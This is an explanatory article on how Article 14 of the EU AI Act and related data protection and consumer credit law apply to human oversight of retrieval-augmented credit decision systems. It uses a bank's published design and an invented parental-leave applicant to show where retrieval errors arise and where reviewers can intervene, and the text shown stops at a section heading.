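# Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act in retrieval-augmented credit decisions: where people should intervene

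## Article 14 and how a retrieval-augmented credit decision is made

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It grades AI systems by the risk they pose to people and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, including credit scoring that can prevent a person from getting a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can supervise them while they run, disregard their output and stop them if necessary.

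The duties fall mostly on the provider and the deployer. The provider is the organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions one from somebody else, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, here usually the lender. The Act's definition of "putting into service", reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes supplying a system for one's own use. A bank that builds its own credit system and runs it under its own name therefore carries both sets of duties.

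Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades. Some now add a language model that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it retrieves passages from a document collection for each question and bases its answer on them. In lending, these passages come from credit policy, the law and the applicant's documents, and the model uses them to write a reasoned recommendation. A person can intervene at several points in this process, with different material to review at each.

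### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 sets out the general duty. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them during the period of use. Because this duty concerns design, a warning in the manual will not satisfy it. Testing before launch will not satisfy it either, because the duty covers the time when the system is running. The paragraph does not require a person to approve every output, so oversight can combine case review, in which a person examines one application and the recommendation on it, with system-level checks on things that affect many applications, such as the document collection.

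Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies to both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, with particular weight on risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. In consumer lending, the rights at stake are mostly rights against discrimination. A foreseeable misuse might be a credit officer treating a drafted recommendation as the decision because the queue is long.

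Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before release, where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows the cited policy passage next to the recommendation. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly rereading of a sample of declined applications. In either case the provider has to identify the measures, and Article 13(3)(d) requires it to describe them in the instructions for use. A lender buying a system can start with those instructions. If they contain no oversight measures, the lender has a problem even before it begins using the system.

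The Act's recitals explain its provisions but are not binding by themselves. According to *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a system should, where appropriate, have operational constraints that it cannot override, and it should include mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The "when" is easy to overlook, but a reject button is of little use to someone who has several thousand recommendations to review and no indication of which ones to reject.

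Paragraph 4 is the most concrete part of the Article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available information speaks against it;
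- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods exist;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For credit, point (a) means, among other things, that a credit officer knows the language model had only a handful of passages to work from when it wrote the recommendation. Point (b) singles out systems that give people recommendations to decide on, such as a drafted decline on a credit officer's screen. Its wording is rather weak because it requires only awareness of automation bias, and a person who knows about the bias may still follow a wrong recommendation. An override under point (d) changes the result for one applicant, while a stop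 under point (e) affects everyone in the queue, so a lender will probably want to give the two powers to different people.

Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately, but only for remote biometric identification. It does not apply to credit decisions, though a lender's own rules may require a second signature.

Article 14 does not define "effectively", which makes it hard to judge whether a given arrangement is adequate. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing for it. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias and had training, and that there is a stop button. This costs little, but a lender could pass with reviewers who catch no errors. Or the auditor can run an empirical test, in which overseers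 work with the system for a set time while somebody records whether they notice and correct faulty outputs. This measures whether oversight works, but it takes specialists, its results may not carry over to other settings, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a change of staff or software. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly where the organisation justifies it after the fact.

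More concrete standards are being developed. The third part of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard, covers human oversight. The table of contents separates retrospective review from alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and lists disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state as distinct functions. It also includes a clause on testing for automation bias and a heading for overload. According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft in Germany until 7 October 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has also issued a guide, which it promised to update once the EU had amended the Act. Both documents can help a designer, but neither creates the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal.

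### What the lender has to do under Article 26

Article 14 describes what a system must make possible, and Article 26 covers who must oversee it. Its second paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the easiest of these for a lender to neglect. A junior analyst who needs a manager's signature to depart from the system's recommendation, and whose targets count applications closed per day, has little authority or support, even if competent and trained. The third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so the Act prescribes no job title, headcount or minimum time per case.

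Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control those data. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. On a plain reading, that covers the policy passages a RAG system fetches as well as the applicant's payslips, which would make maintaining the document collection a legal duty of the lender. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and inform people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

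The fifth paragraph obliges deployers to monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that its use presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. A bank or other financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty. This does not apply to the second paragraph, so a bank must still find competent people and give them authority.

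### When the duties start

None of this binds lenders yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among those uses and gives the earlier date as 2 August 2026, so lenders have sixteen more months. Legislators postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late.

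The postponement did not change the substance of Articles 14 and 26. The amending regulation's changes run in numerical order and skip both, going from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. The European Commission's consolidated text marks new and amended passages, and it has none marked in Article 14. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows no insertions or deletions in either Article. A lender that designed its oversight around the 2024 wording can therefore keep that design.

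Two neighbouring provisions did change. One is Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. This change does not relax Article 26, which still requires the people who exercise oversight to have the necessary competence.

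The other change concerns systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the application date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems for use by public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Relying on this exemption looks risky for a private lender that launches a RAG pipeline in 2027, because lenders often replace language models and search components, and each replacement could count as a significant design change.

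### From documents to a recommendation

Some steps of a RAG pipeline for credit run in advance, and others run for each application. The steps below are typical, though products differ in detail.

The lender first assembles a document collection containing the credit policy manual, product rules, relevant legislation and perhaps internal guidance notes. For each case, the applicant's payslips, bank statements and letters form a second, smaller collection. Somebody has to decide which policy documents belong in the first collection and record their version and effective date. Old versions often stay in the archive because the lender may have to explain why it granted or refused a loan years ago under earlier rules.

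Software then splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, because search works better on short units than on a whole manual. A split can leave a rule in one passage and its exception in the next. An embedding model, a neural network trained to represent meaning as numbers, converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The index stores these vectors with the text and any labels the lender has attached, such as version and date.

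When an application comes in, a template or a language model, not a credit officer, usually writes the search query from the application data. The query might be "income assessment, salaried employee, personal loan". If it leaves out an unusual circumstance, the search cannot match documents to that circumstance.

Retrieval is the step that searches the collection and returns a list of candidate passages. The embedding model turns the query into a vector **q**, and the system compares it with the vector **d** of each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

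cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system keeps the passages with the highest values, say the top 50, and many systems add a keyword search to catch exact terms. Cosine similarity measures closeness of subject but not whether a passage is still in force, so the system can separate current from withdrawn policy only if someone has recorded the dates and the search filters on them.

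A second model then reranks the candidates by processing the query together with each passage and scoring how well the passage answers it. This is more precise than comparing two vectors computed separately, but much slower, so systems apply it to 50 candidates rather than the whole collection. The system keeps the best few, perhaps five, and the language model never receives the rest.

In the generation step, the language model receives its instructions, the application data and the retained passages, and writes a recommendation that cites them. This recommendation is usually what the credit officer reads, and the officer may be able to click through to a cited passage. The officer can see the 45 candidate passages that were dropped only if the provider built a view for them.

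Alongside these steps, a statistical credit score estimates how likely the applicant is to default, using structured data such as income, existing debts and payment history, and patterns in past loans. It needs no policy text. A lender can check scores in bulk by comparing old ones with what borrowers later repaid. The written recommendation has no similar benchmark, so a reviewer needs to know the relevant rule to check whether the recommendation applied it.

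### A real design: Monte dei Paschi di Siena and Experian

The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena and the credit data company Experian gave a worked example of such a combination in 2025. In *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*, Quirini, Guerra and Mariani place a RAG layer behind a conventional automated decision system for household loans, mortgages and overdrafts.

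In the conventional system, one component estimates the probability and severity of an event such as default or early delinquency. Another assesses affordability by combining ratios, such as debt to income, with groupings of customer behaviour. A set of yes-or-no rules flags warning signs in the applicant's history with the bank and the credit bureaus. The system also projects the loan's expected profit as a net present value with a mean and a standard deviation. It uses these results to approve the application, reject it, or refer it for manual review.

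The outcome and its supporting indicators then pass to the RAG layer, whose collection holds Italian banking law, the code of conduct for credit information systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the AI Act and the bank's internal credit policies. The layer checks whether the proposed outcome agrees with those texts, and either confirms it or flags it for revision or escalation. It also writes the reasons, as a table or in prose. In Quirini and colleagues' example, the explanation cites a 33% instalment burden, a projected loss of €640 and the section of policy whose thresholds the request fails to meet. Each source has a version number, the date of its last review and the name of an internal custodian. If the system finds too little material, or nothing reliable, the model is supposed to abstain and flag the case for human review.

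Much of this suits Article 14 well. A reviewer can check the version numbers and custodians, and abstention is a built-in measure of the kind paragraph 3 describes. But the paper presents an architecture and reports no measured results, such as how often the layer abstains, how often its flags are right, or how often it confirms a proposal that policy forbids. Its claims that the design resists hallucination (fluent text without a factual basis) rest on how the parts fit together, so a bank considering the design would have to measure its performance itself.

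The human role is also not fully settled. Quirini and colleagues describe a "four-eyes" model supported by AI, in which the analyst uses the generated account to evaluate the system's proposal critically. In banking, "four-eyes" ordinarily means review by two people, but here a language model replaces one of them. Quirini and colleagues do not specify whether an analyst looks at every rejection or only at referred and flagged cases. It is also a little unclear what the RAG layer may do to a proposal, because they write in one place that it leaves the original decision logic untouched and in another that it may verify, justify or refine the outcome.

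### An invented lender and one applicant

The lender in this example and all its figures are invented. It runs a pipeline much like the Italian one, with a reranking step, and handles 10,000 applications a month. Of these, 2,500 end in a proposed decline. In 1,000 of the 10,000, the right answer depends on an exception clause in the credit policy, and some of those applications are also among the proposed declines.

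An applicant earned €3,000 a month for twenty months, then went on parental leave and has received €1,500 a month for the last four. She wants a loan with a monthly instalment of €600, and the lender does not allow instalments above 35% of income. Under the parental leave clause in the current policy, the lender averages income over 24 months. That gives (20 × 3,000 + 4 × 1,500) / 24 = €2,750, so the instalment takes up about 22% of her income and is within the limit. The superseded version of the clause counts only the last three months, which puts her income at €1,500 and the instalment at 40%, above the limit.

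The current clause is the governing clause, meaning the passage of current credit policy or law that determines how a particular application must be treated. The document collection contains both versions, which are worded almost identically except for the number of months.

The lender's scoring system proposes a decline because it takes its income figure from the last three months of account data. The RAG layer is meant to catch this. If the current clause reaches the language model, the model can flag the conflict, and a credit officer can approve the loan. If only the superseded clause reaches it, the model is likely to confirm the decline and cite a genuine passage of the lender's policy in support. The abstention rule that Quirini and colleagues describe would probably not help the applicant, because the model has found a directly relevant passage, and nothing marks that passage as unreliable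 unless the pipeline checks its effective date.

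## Deciding what the duty covers and which step is the decision

In the parental leave case, the mistake happens in the search, which gives the language model the superseded clause instead of the current one. If the law treated the search as a separate office tool, Article 14 would not cover it, and the lender could limit oversight to the recommendation on the officer's screen. Before placing any check, a designer therefore has to determine what the high-risk system includes. The designer also has to know which step is legally the decision about the applicant, because data protection and consumer credit law, which already apply, give her rights that depend on it.

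### What point 5(b) covers

Point 5(b) of Annex III makes an AI system high-risk if its intended purpose is to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed reading of this provision. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and closed the consultation in July. It had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even a final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national market surveillance authorities will probably follow the Commission.

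The draft describes creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe under a contract. A system that evaluates creditworthiness falls within point 5(b) even if it produces no score. A RAG layer that assesses in prose whether an applicant can afford her instalments is therefore within scope. A system that only sets prices is out of scope, unless one integrated process both assesses the borrower and prices the loan.

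The duty does not cover loans to companies, even where the lender assesses an owner who backs the loan. The Commission also excludes some products it considers non-essential, such as travel loans and premium credit cards. This exclusion is of little use to a lender that runs one pipeline for all personal loans, because a system used for both essential and non-essential credit is high-risk. A provider that claims otherwise has to prove it to the authority.

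The fraud exception is broader. A tool whose main purpose is to detect forged payslips falls outside point 5(b) even if the credit assessment later uses its output.

Adding a person to the process does not change the system's classification. Under paragraph 70 of the draft, classification depends only on the intended purpose, so a system for evaluating creditworthiness is high-risk whether it declines applicants on its own or drafts advice for an officer who reads every file. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement the provider must meet because the system is high-risk. The person's role can still be evidence that the system does only a minor task, such as tidying a text that an officer has already finished, but a button for approving a recommended decline is not evidence of that.

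### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some systems on the Annex III list do too little to matter, and Article 6(3) lets their providers treat them as not high-risk. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into fixed folders;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
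- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly and in light of the exemption's purpose, which is to exempt systems that do not materially influence decisions. The provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies and documents the assessment before releasing the system. Authorities can ask to see the assessment. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The EU's amending regulation shortened the registration form but kept this duty.

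A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation. Credit scoring is profiling by design. A generated recommendation that compares an applicant's instalment with her income and concludes that she cannot afford the loan is very probably profiling too. Software that copies the salary from her payslip into a form is not profiling, because it draws no conclusion about her.

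### The retriever, the reranker and the generator

If each part of the pipeline were a separate product, there would be a fair case for exempting the retriever, because Recital 53 of the Act gives indexing and searching as examples of preparatory tasks. The case for exempting the reranker would be weaker. Under paragraph 93 of the draft, a system that ranks input data, or labels some of it less useful, will probably not count as performing a narrow procedural task. In the Commission's example of software for visa files, the exemption depends on the software not filtering out or hiding documents, whereas a reranker that passes on 5 of 50 passages hides the other 45.

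The provider could still argue that reranking is preparatory, but it differs only in degree from retrieval, which also ranks passages, by cosine similarity, and drops far more of them. The provider could not plausibly make the same argument for the generator, because the Commission does not treat a system as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case.

The lender's pipeline, though, is classified as a whole rather than part by part. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems whose joint output materially influences an individual decision count as one system for classification, and a module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. The Commission's stated reason is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting up their products. The score, retriever, reranker and generator together produce the recommendation, so they make up one high-risk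 system, even if the reranker comes from another company. The provider has to design the whole system for oversight.

Under paragraph 76, a tool may fall outside the high-risk system if it is separable and does not feed the outputs that influence a case. A policy search page where officers type their own general questions could qualify. If the lender connects the same search engine to the application data and passes its results to the generator, that use is part of the high-risk system.

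The draft is less clear about software at the start of the pipeline. It exempts a tool that translates applications for public benefits, on the ground that translation is unavoidable but not decisive. The same reasoning could cover software that reads payslips, but a lender would be unwise to leave such software out of its oversight plan on that basis. If the software reads €1,500 as €7,500, the ratio of instalment to income falls from 40% to 8%.

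### Two chatbots in a benefits office

The draft's examples closest to a RAG system involve public benefits, which fall under point 5(a) of Annex III. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also includes them. In one, a case handler asks a chatbot legal questions about one person's application for care benefits. The handler remains responsible for the decision, but the chatbot is high-risk because its answers are specific to the case and materially influence the outcome. In the other, the handler asks a chatbot for facts, such as the applicant's age. This chatbot is exempt because it returns existing information without evaluating it, and the handler has to review that information before deciding.

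A third example falls between the other two. A system that refers an official to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can be preparatory, provided it does not analyse the case at hand.

The reasoning about legal answers also applies well to credit. "Which income rule applies to this applicant after parental leave, and what income does it give?" is a legal question about one person, and the answer determines whether her instalment is 22% or 40% of her income. But the reasoning does not extend to every legal answer in lending, because point 5(b) covers only creditworthiness, whereas point 5(a) covers eligibility for benefits in general. A chatbot that tells an officer which notice to attach to a contract also gives a case-specific legal answer, but that answer has no bearing on anyone's ability to repay.

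The exemption for factual answers carries over less well, because much of what a credit officer would call a fact about income is calculated under some policy clause. "Her employer paid her €1,500 in March" states an existing fact, but "Her monthly income is €1,500" already applies the superseded three-month rule. The exemption therefore covers only reading figures off documents.

Describing a retriever as a reference tool would be hard to defend where the software writes the query from the applicant's own data and a generator turns the results into a recommendation. Some providers may still describe theirs that way because of the example with legal references.

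### Which step is the decision

The AI Act's scope is broad and depends on the system's purpose, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a single decision about a single person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

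A lender may still decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR where the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score on a woman whom a lender then refused a loan, and it argued that it had merely prepared the lender's decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned that, if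 only the lender's final act counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The ruling makes it much less safe for lenders to rely on their earlier answer to Article 22, that the software only advises and a person decides.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* probably still applies to a lender with its own pipeline, although the case involved two organisations and the lender can fairly object that it has no such gap, since it holds all the information itself. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and that reading does not depend on who employs the people doing the calculation. If the lender's own officers approve whatever appears on the screen, the lender's final decision is arguably automated as well.

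The Court did not say what percentage of confirmed recommendations would count as "drawing strongly" on them. Suppose the invented lender's officers confirm 2,480 of the 2,500 declines proposed in a month. That 99% rate proves little by itself, because officers should confirm correct recommendations. It looks worse if, according to the logs, they also rarely open the cited clause and spend under a minute on each case. To argue that its officers make the decisions, a lender needs records of what they looked at and which recommendations they departed from.

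For the applicant on parental leave, the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR could be the score, the generated recommendation or the officer's signature. The retrieval step settled her case in practice, but a list of policy passages is hardly a decision about a person, so Article 22 would apply to a later step. A design document therefore has to separate what Article 14 covers from which step is the decision. The retriever is part of the high-risk system, so Article 14 covers it, but it is probably never "the decision".

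### What the applicant can ask for

When a decision falls under Article 22, the GDPR also entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025, after a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over an algorithm or describing every computing step is not enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that some of this information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

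The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for a RAG pipeline. A fluent letter about the 35% limit would not tell the applicant that the system had counted three months of income. The lender can explain this only if it logged which version of the clause reached the language model. The useful explanation in her case is that her income, averaged over 24 months, would have put the loan within the limit.

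The Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, has a lower threshold than Article 22 of the GDPR. Its Article 18 applies where the creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by showing that an officer took part. The consumer can request human intervention, which consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. Member States had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The Directive generally covers consumer credit up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages.

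A lender in its scope therefore needs someone who can reopen a case on request, regardless of how it reviews cases before the decision. That person needs access to the current policy, because rereading the generated text would only repeat the error. According to the Commission's draft, complaint-handling software falls outside point 5(b) as long as it does not reassess the person's creditworthiness. An AI tool that helps the reviewer recalculate affordability would fall within point 5(b).

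Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions that the deployer bases on a high-risk system's output and that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision need not be solely automated, so Article 86 fills a gap where an officer really made the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Consumer Credit Directive largely does so for ordinary loans, so Article 86 may matter more for mortgages.

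The more natural reading of the Act is that credit applicants cannot rely on Article 86 until December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies them, does not apply to credit systems until then. The wording leaves room for argument, though, because Article 86 is outside the sections that the European Union postponed, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026.

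### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate omnibus law on data. Under the proposal, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision, which would remove one of the main obstacles to fully automated lending. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects to the Commission's plan to move away from it.

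The Commission's proposal to change Article 22 met resistance among the Member States. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February 2026, reworked the proposal. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. The draft is still subject to negotiation, including with the Parliament, so the existing Article 22 is the one to design for until an amending law appears in the Official Journal. Lenders would also gain less from the change than they might expect, because the rights under the Consumer Credit Directive do not depend on Article 22.

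### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that Article 22 and Article 14 require different things, so one officer's signature may not satisfy both. They distinguish a person *in* the loop, without whose contribution the process cannot produce a decision, from a person *on* the loop, who can prevent or change decisions that the process produces by default. They argue that Article 22, on its wording, requires a person to be present in the chain, which an officer who approves everything can satisfy. Article 14 requires effective oversight by someone with the preparation and the means to correct the system. A well-prepared supervisor of an automated process may therefore protect applicants better than an officer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day.

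This argument is persuasive about rubber-stamping, but it overstates the legal contrast. Data protection authorities have never treated a person's mere presence as enough under Article 22. Their 2018 guidelines, which the European Data Protection Board endorsed, require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In *SCHUFA*, the Court similarly looked beyond the lender's formal role to how strongly it relied on the score. Baum and Laux are right about the wording of Article 22, and they limit their claim about the article to that wording.

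Baum and Laux's account of oversight also fits Article 14 imperfectly. They conclude that an overseer, as such, is never a necessary link in the decision chain. But Article 14(5), under the heading of human oversight, makes confirmation by two people a necessary link for remote biometric identification. This does not refute their taxonomy, because they say they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms. Still, a lender should not read Article 14 as ruling out mandatory sign-off.

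The remaining difference is one of timing and scope. Baum and Laux distinguish a supervisor who can step in before an output takes effect from one who reviews past operations and improves future ones. Suppose the lender sends out declines automatically and an expert team rereads 100 of them every Friday. The team may find that the superseded clause is still in the collection and have it removed, which is valuable oversight under Article 14. But every applicant declined that week has still had a solely automated decision, so the lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 and the safeguards that go with it.

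In the reverse arrangement, careful officers who check each decline against the policy manual may well satisfy Article 22. But Article 14 also calls for people who can detect anomalies in the system's operation, and if nobody looks across cases, no one may notice that forty parental leave applications failed for the same reason.

The same officer can take part in a decision and oversee the system, but Baum and Laux warn that the two roles conflict, because a person who has to keep the process moving loses some critical distance from it. They propose adding a structurally independent overseer who reviews aggregate patterns. In a bank, this could be someone outside the lending department whose targets do not depend on the number of cases closed.

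### Systems already in use, and what counts as a significant change

Article 111(2) may exempt a lender that launches its pipeline before 2 December 2027 from almost the whole Act, including Article 14, until the lender significantly changes the design. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive still apply.

Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation ties the exemption to a system's "type and model" and the date its first unit lawfully reached the EU market. If a vendor sells a credit product to one bank in October 2027, another bank can put the same product into service in 2028 and still benefit from the exemption, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that builds its own pipeline can rely only on its own launch date.

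The amending regulation gives no test for a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An older system never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so asking whether the provider foresaw the change helps little. In practice, the question is whether the change affects matters such as accuracy and human oversight, or alters the system's intended purpose.

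Replacing the reranker could well qualify. The new model may send different clauses to the generator, which may change the recommendations even though the officer's screen looks the same. A lender can test this by running a few thousand past applications through both versions and comparing which passages reach the generator. If the new version omits the governing clause in cases where the old one included it, accuracy has changed, and it would be hard to call the replacement insignificant. If the results are nearly identical, the lender can reasonably argue that the replacement is insignificant and has a record to support this. The argument could still fail, because no authority has set a threshold.

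Replacing an old policy in the document collection with its new version seems closer to ordinary operation than to a change of design, because the pipeline is built to handle such updates. A lender should not lose its exemption for correcting the parental leave clause. Replacing the whole collection is harder to defend as ordinary operation, particularly if the lender also splits the documents differently, switches to a new embedding model or adds rules for a product the system did not cover before.

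### How the European Banking Authority fits the Act into banking law

Banks already follow detailed rules on credit and governance, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidelines for EU bank supervision, has examined how the AI Act fits with them. In January 2025 it began comparing the Act's high-risk requirements with banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness and credit scoring, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). The EBA confirmed that some requirements overlap and that the Act addresses this partly through targeted derogations for financial institutions. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports. For 2026 and 2027, the EBA planned to promote a common approach among financial supervisors and cooperation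 with market surveillance authorities.

A bank can therefore build on its existing practices. Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, lenders should already understand the automated models they use in credit decisions and the models' limitations. The Act also treats a bank's internal governance as meeting most of the duty to run a quality management system. Article 14 has no such derogation, so a bank that provides its own system has to design it for human oversight like any other provider.

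Existing controls are also likely to miss the error in the parental leave case. An applicant whom the bank wrongly declines never becomes a borrower, so she never appears when the bank compares its scores with later repayments.

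## How errors travel from retrieval to the final recommendation

Each step in a RAG pipeline works only with what the previous step passed on. If the search misses a clause, the reranker cannot restore it, and the language model writes its recommendation without it. This is an omission error, which occurs when a needed passage never reaches the language model. A credit officer who reads only the recommendation sees no sign that anything is missing.

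*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways these systems failed in three projects in research support, teaching and biomedicine. In three of them, the answer never reaches the model, because the collection lacks it, the search ranks it too low or a later step drops it. In the other four, the model has the material and still answers badly. The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and its models are long out of date, but later work has kept the division between failures before and after the material reaches the model.

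*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors in retrieval from errors in using the retrieved text. It defines context as sufficient when the retrieved passages contain enough information to support a plausible answer. A wrong answer despite sufficient context is a failure of use, while a wrong answer without it suggests a retrieval problem. The paper found many errors of both kinds in 2024 models. Without sufficient context, the larger models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, partly from what they had learned in training, but they often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it.

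This definition has a gap for lending because it only requires the passages to support a plausible answer, which may be wrong. The superseded parental leave clause therefore counts as sufficient context.

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, measured how often each stage causes errors. They gave a typical industry pipeline 3,108 questions on finance, law and medicine, and it got 832 wrong. Their software attributed 239 of these errors to document splitting, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. These labels are unreliable, matching the researchers' own judgement only 57.8% of the time. But the researchers also examined 377 errors by hand and traced 284, about three-quarters, to a step before generation.

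Seven failures matter most in a credit pipeline:

| Stage | Failure | Usual cause | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A superseded document is still there | Nobody removed it or recorded when it expired | The recommendation cites a real passage that is no longer in force |
| Splitting | A clause falls into two passages | The software cuts at a fixed length | A passage in the index starts or stops in the middle of a rule |
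| Query | The query misses the relevant fact | The template has no field for it | The logged query does not mention it |
| Retrieval | The search does not return the needed passage | The wording differs, or similar passages score higher | The passage is missing from the logged candidates |
| Reranking | The needed passage ranks too low | The model keeps only a few passages | The passage is among the candidates but not in the model's input |
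| Generation | Passages conflict | Two versions, or a rule and its exception, both reach the model | Both are in the model's input, but the text may cite only one |
| Generation | The model misapplies the right passage | It misreads a condition or a number | The citation is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it |

Only the last of these is reliably visible to someone who reads the recommendation and its cited passage. A reviewer can find the others by checking the logs, the index or the collection, if the lender keeps them.

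### Old versions and broken clauses

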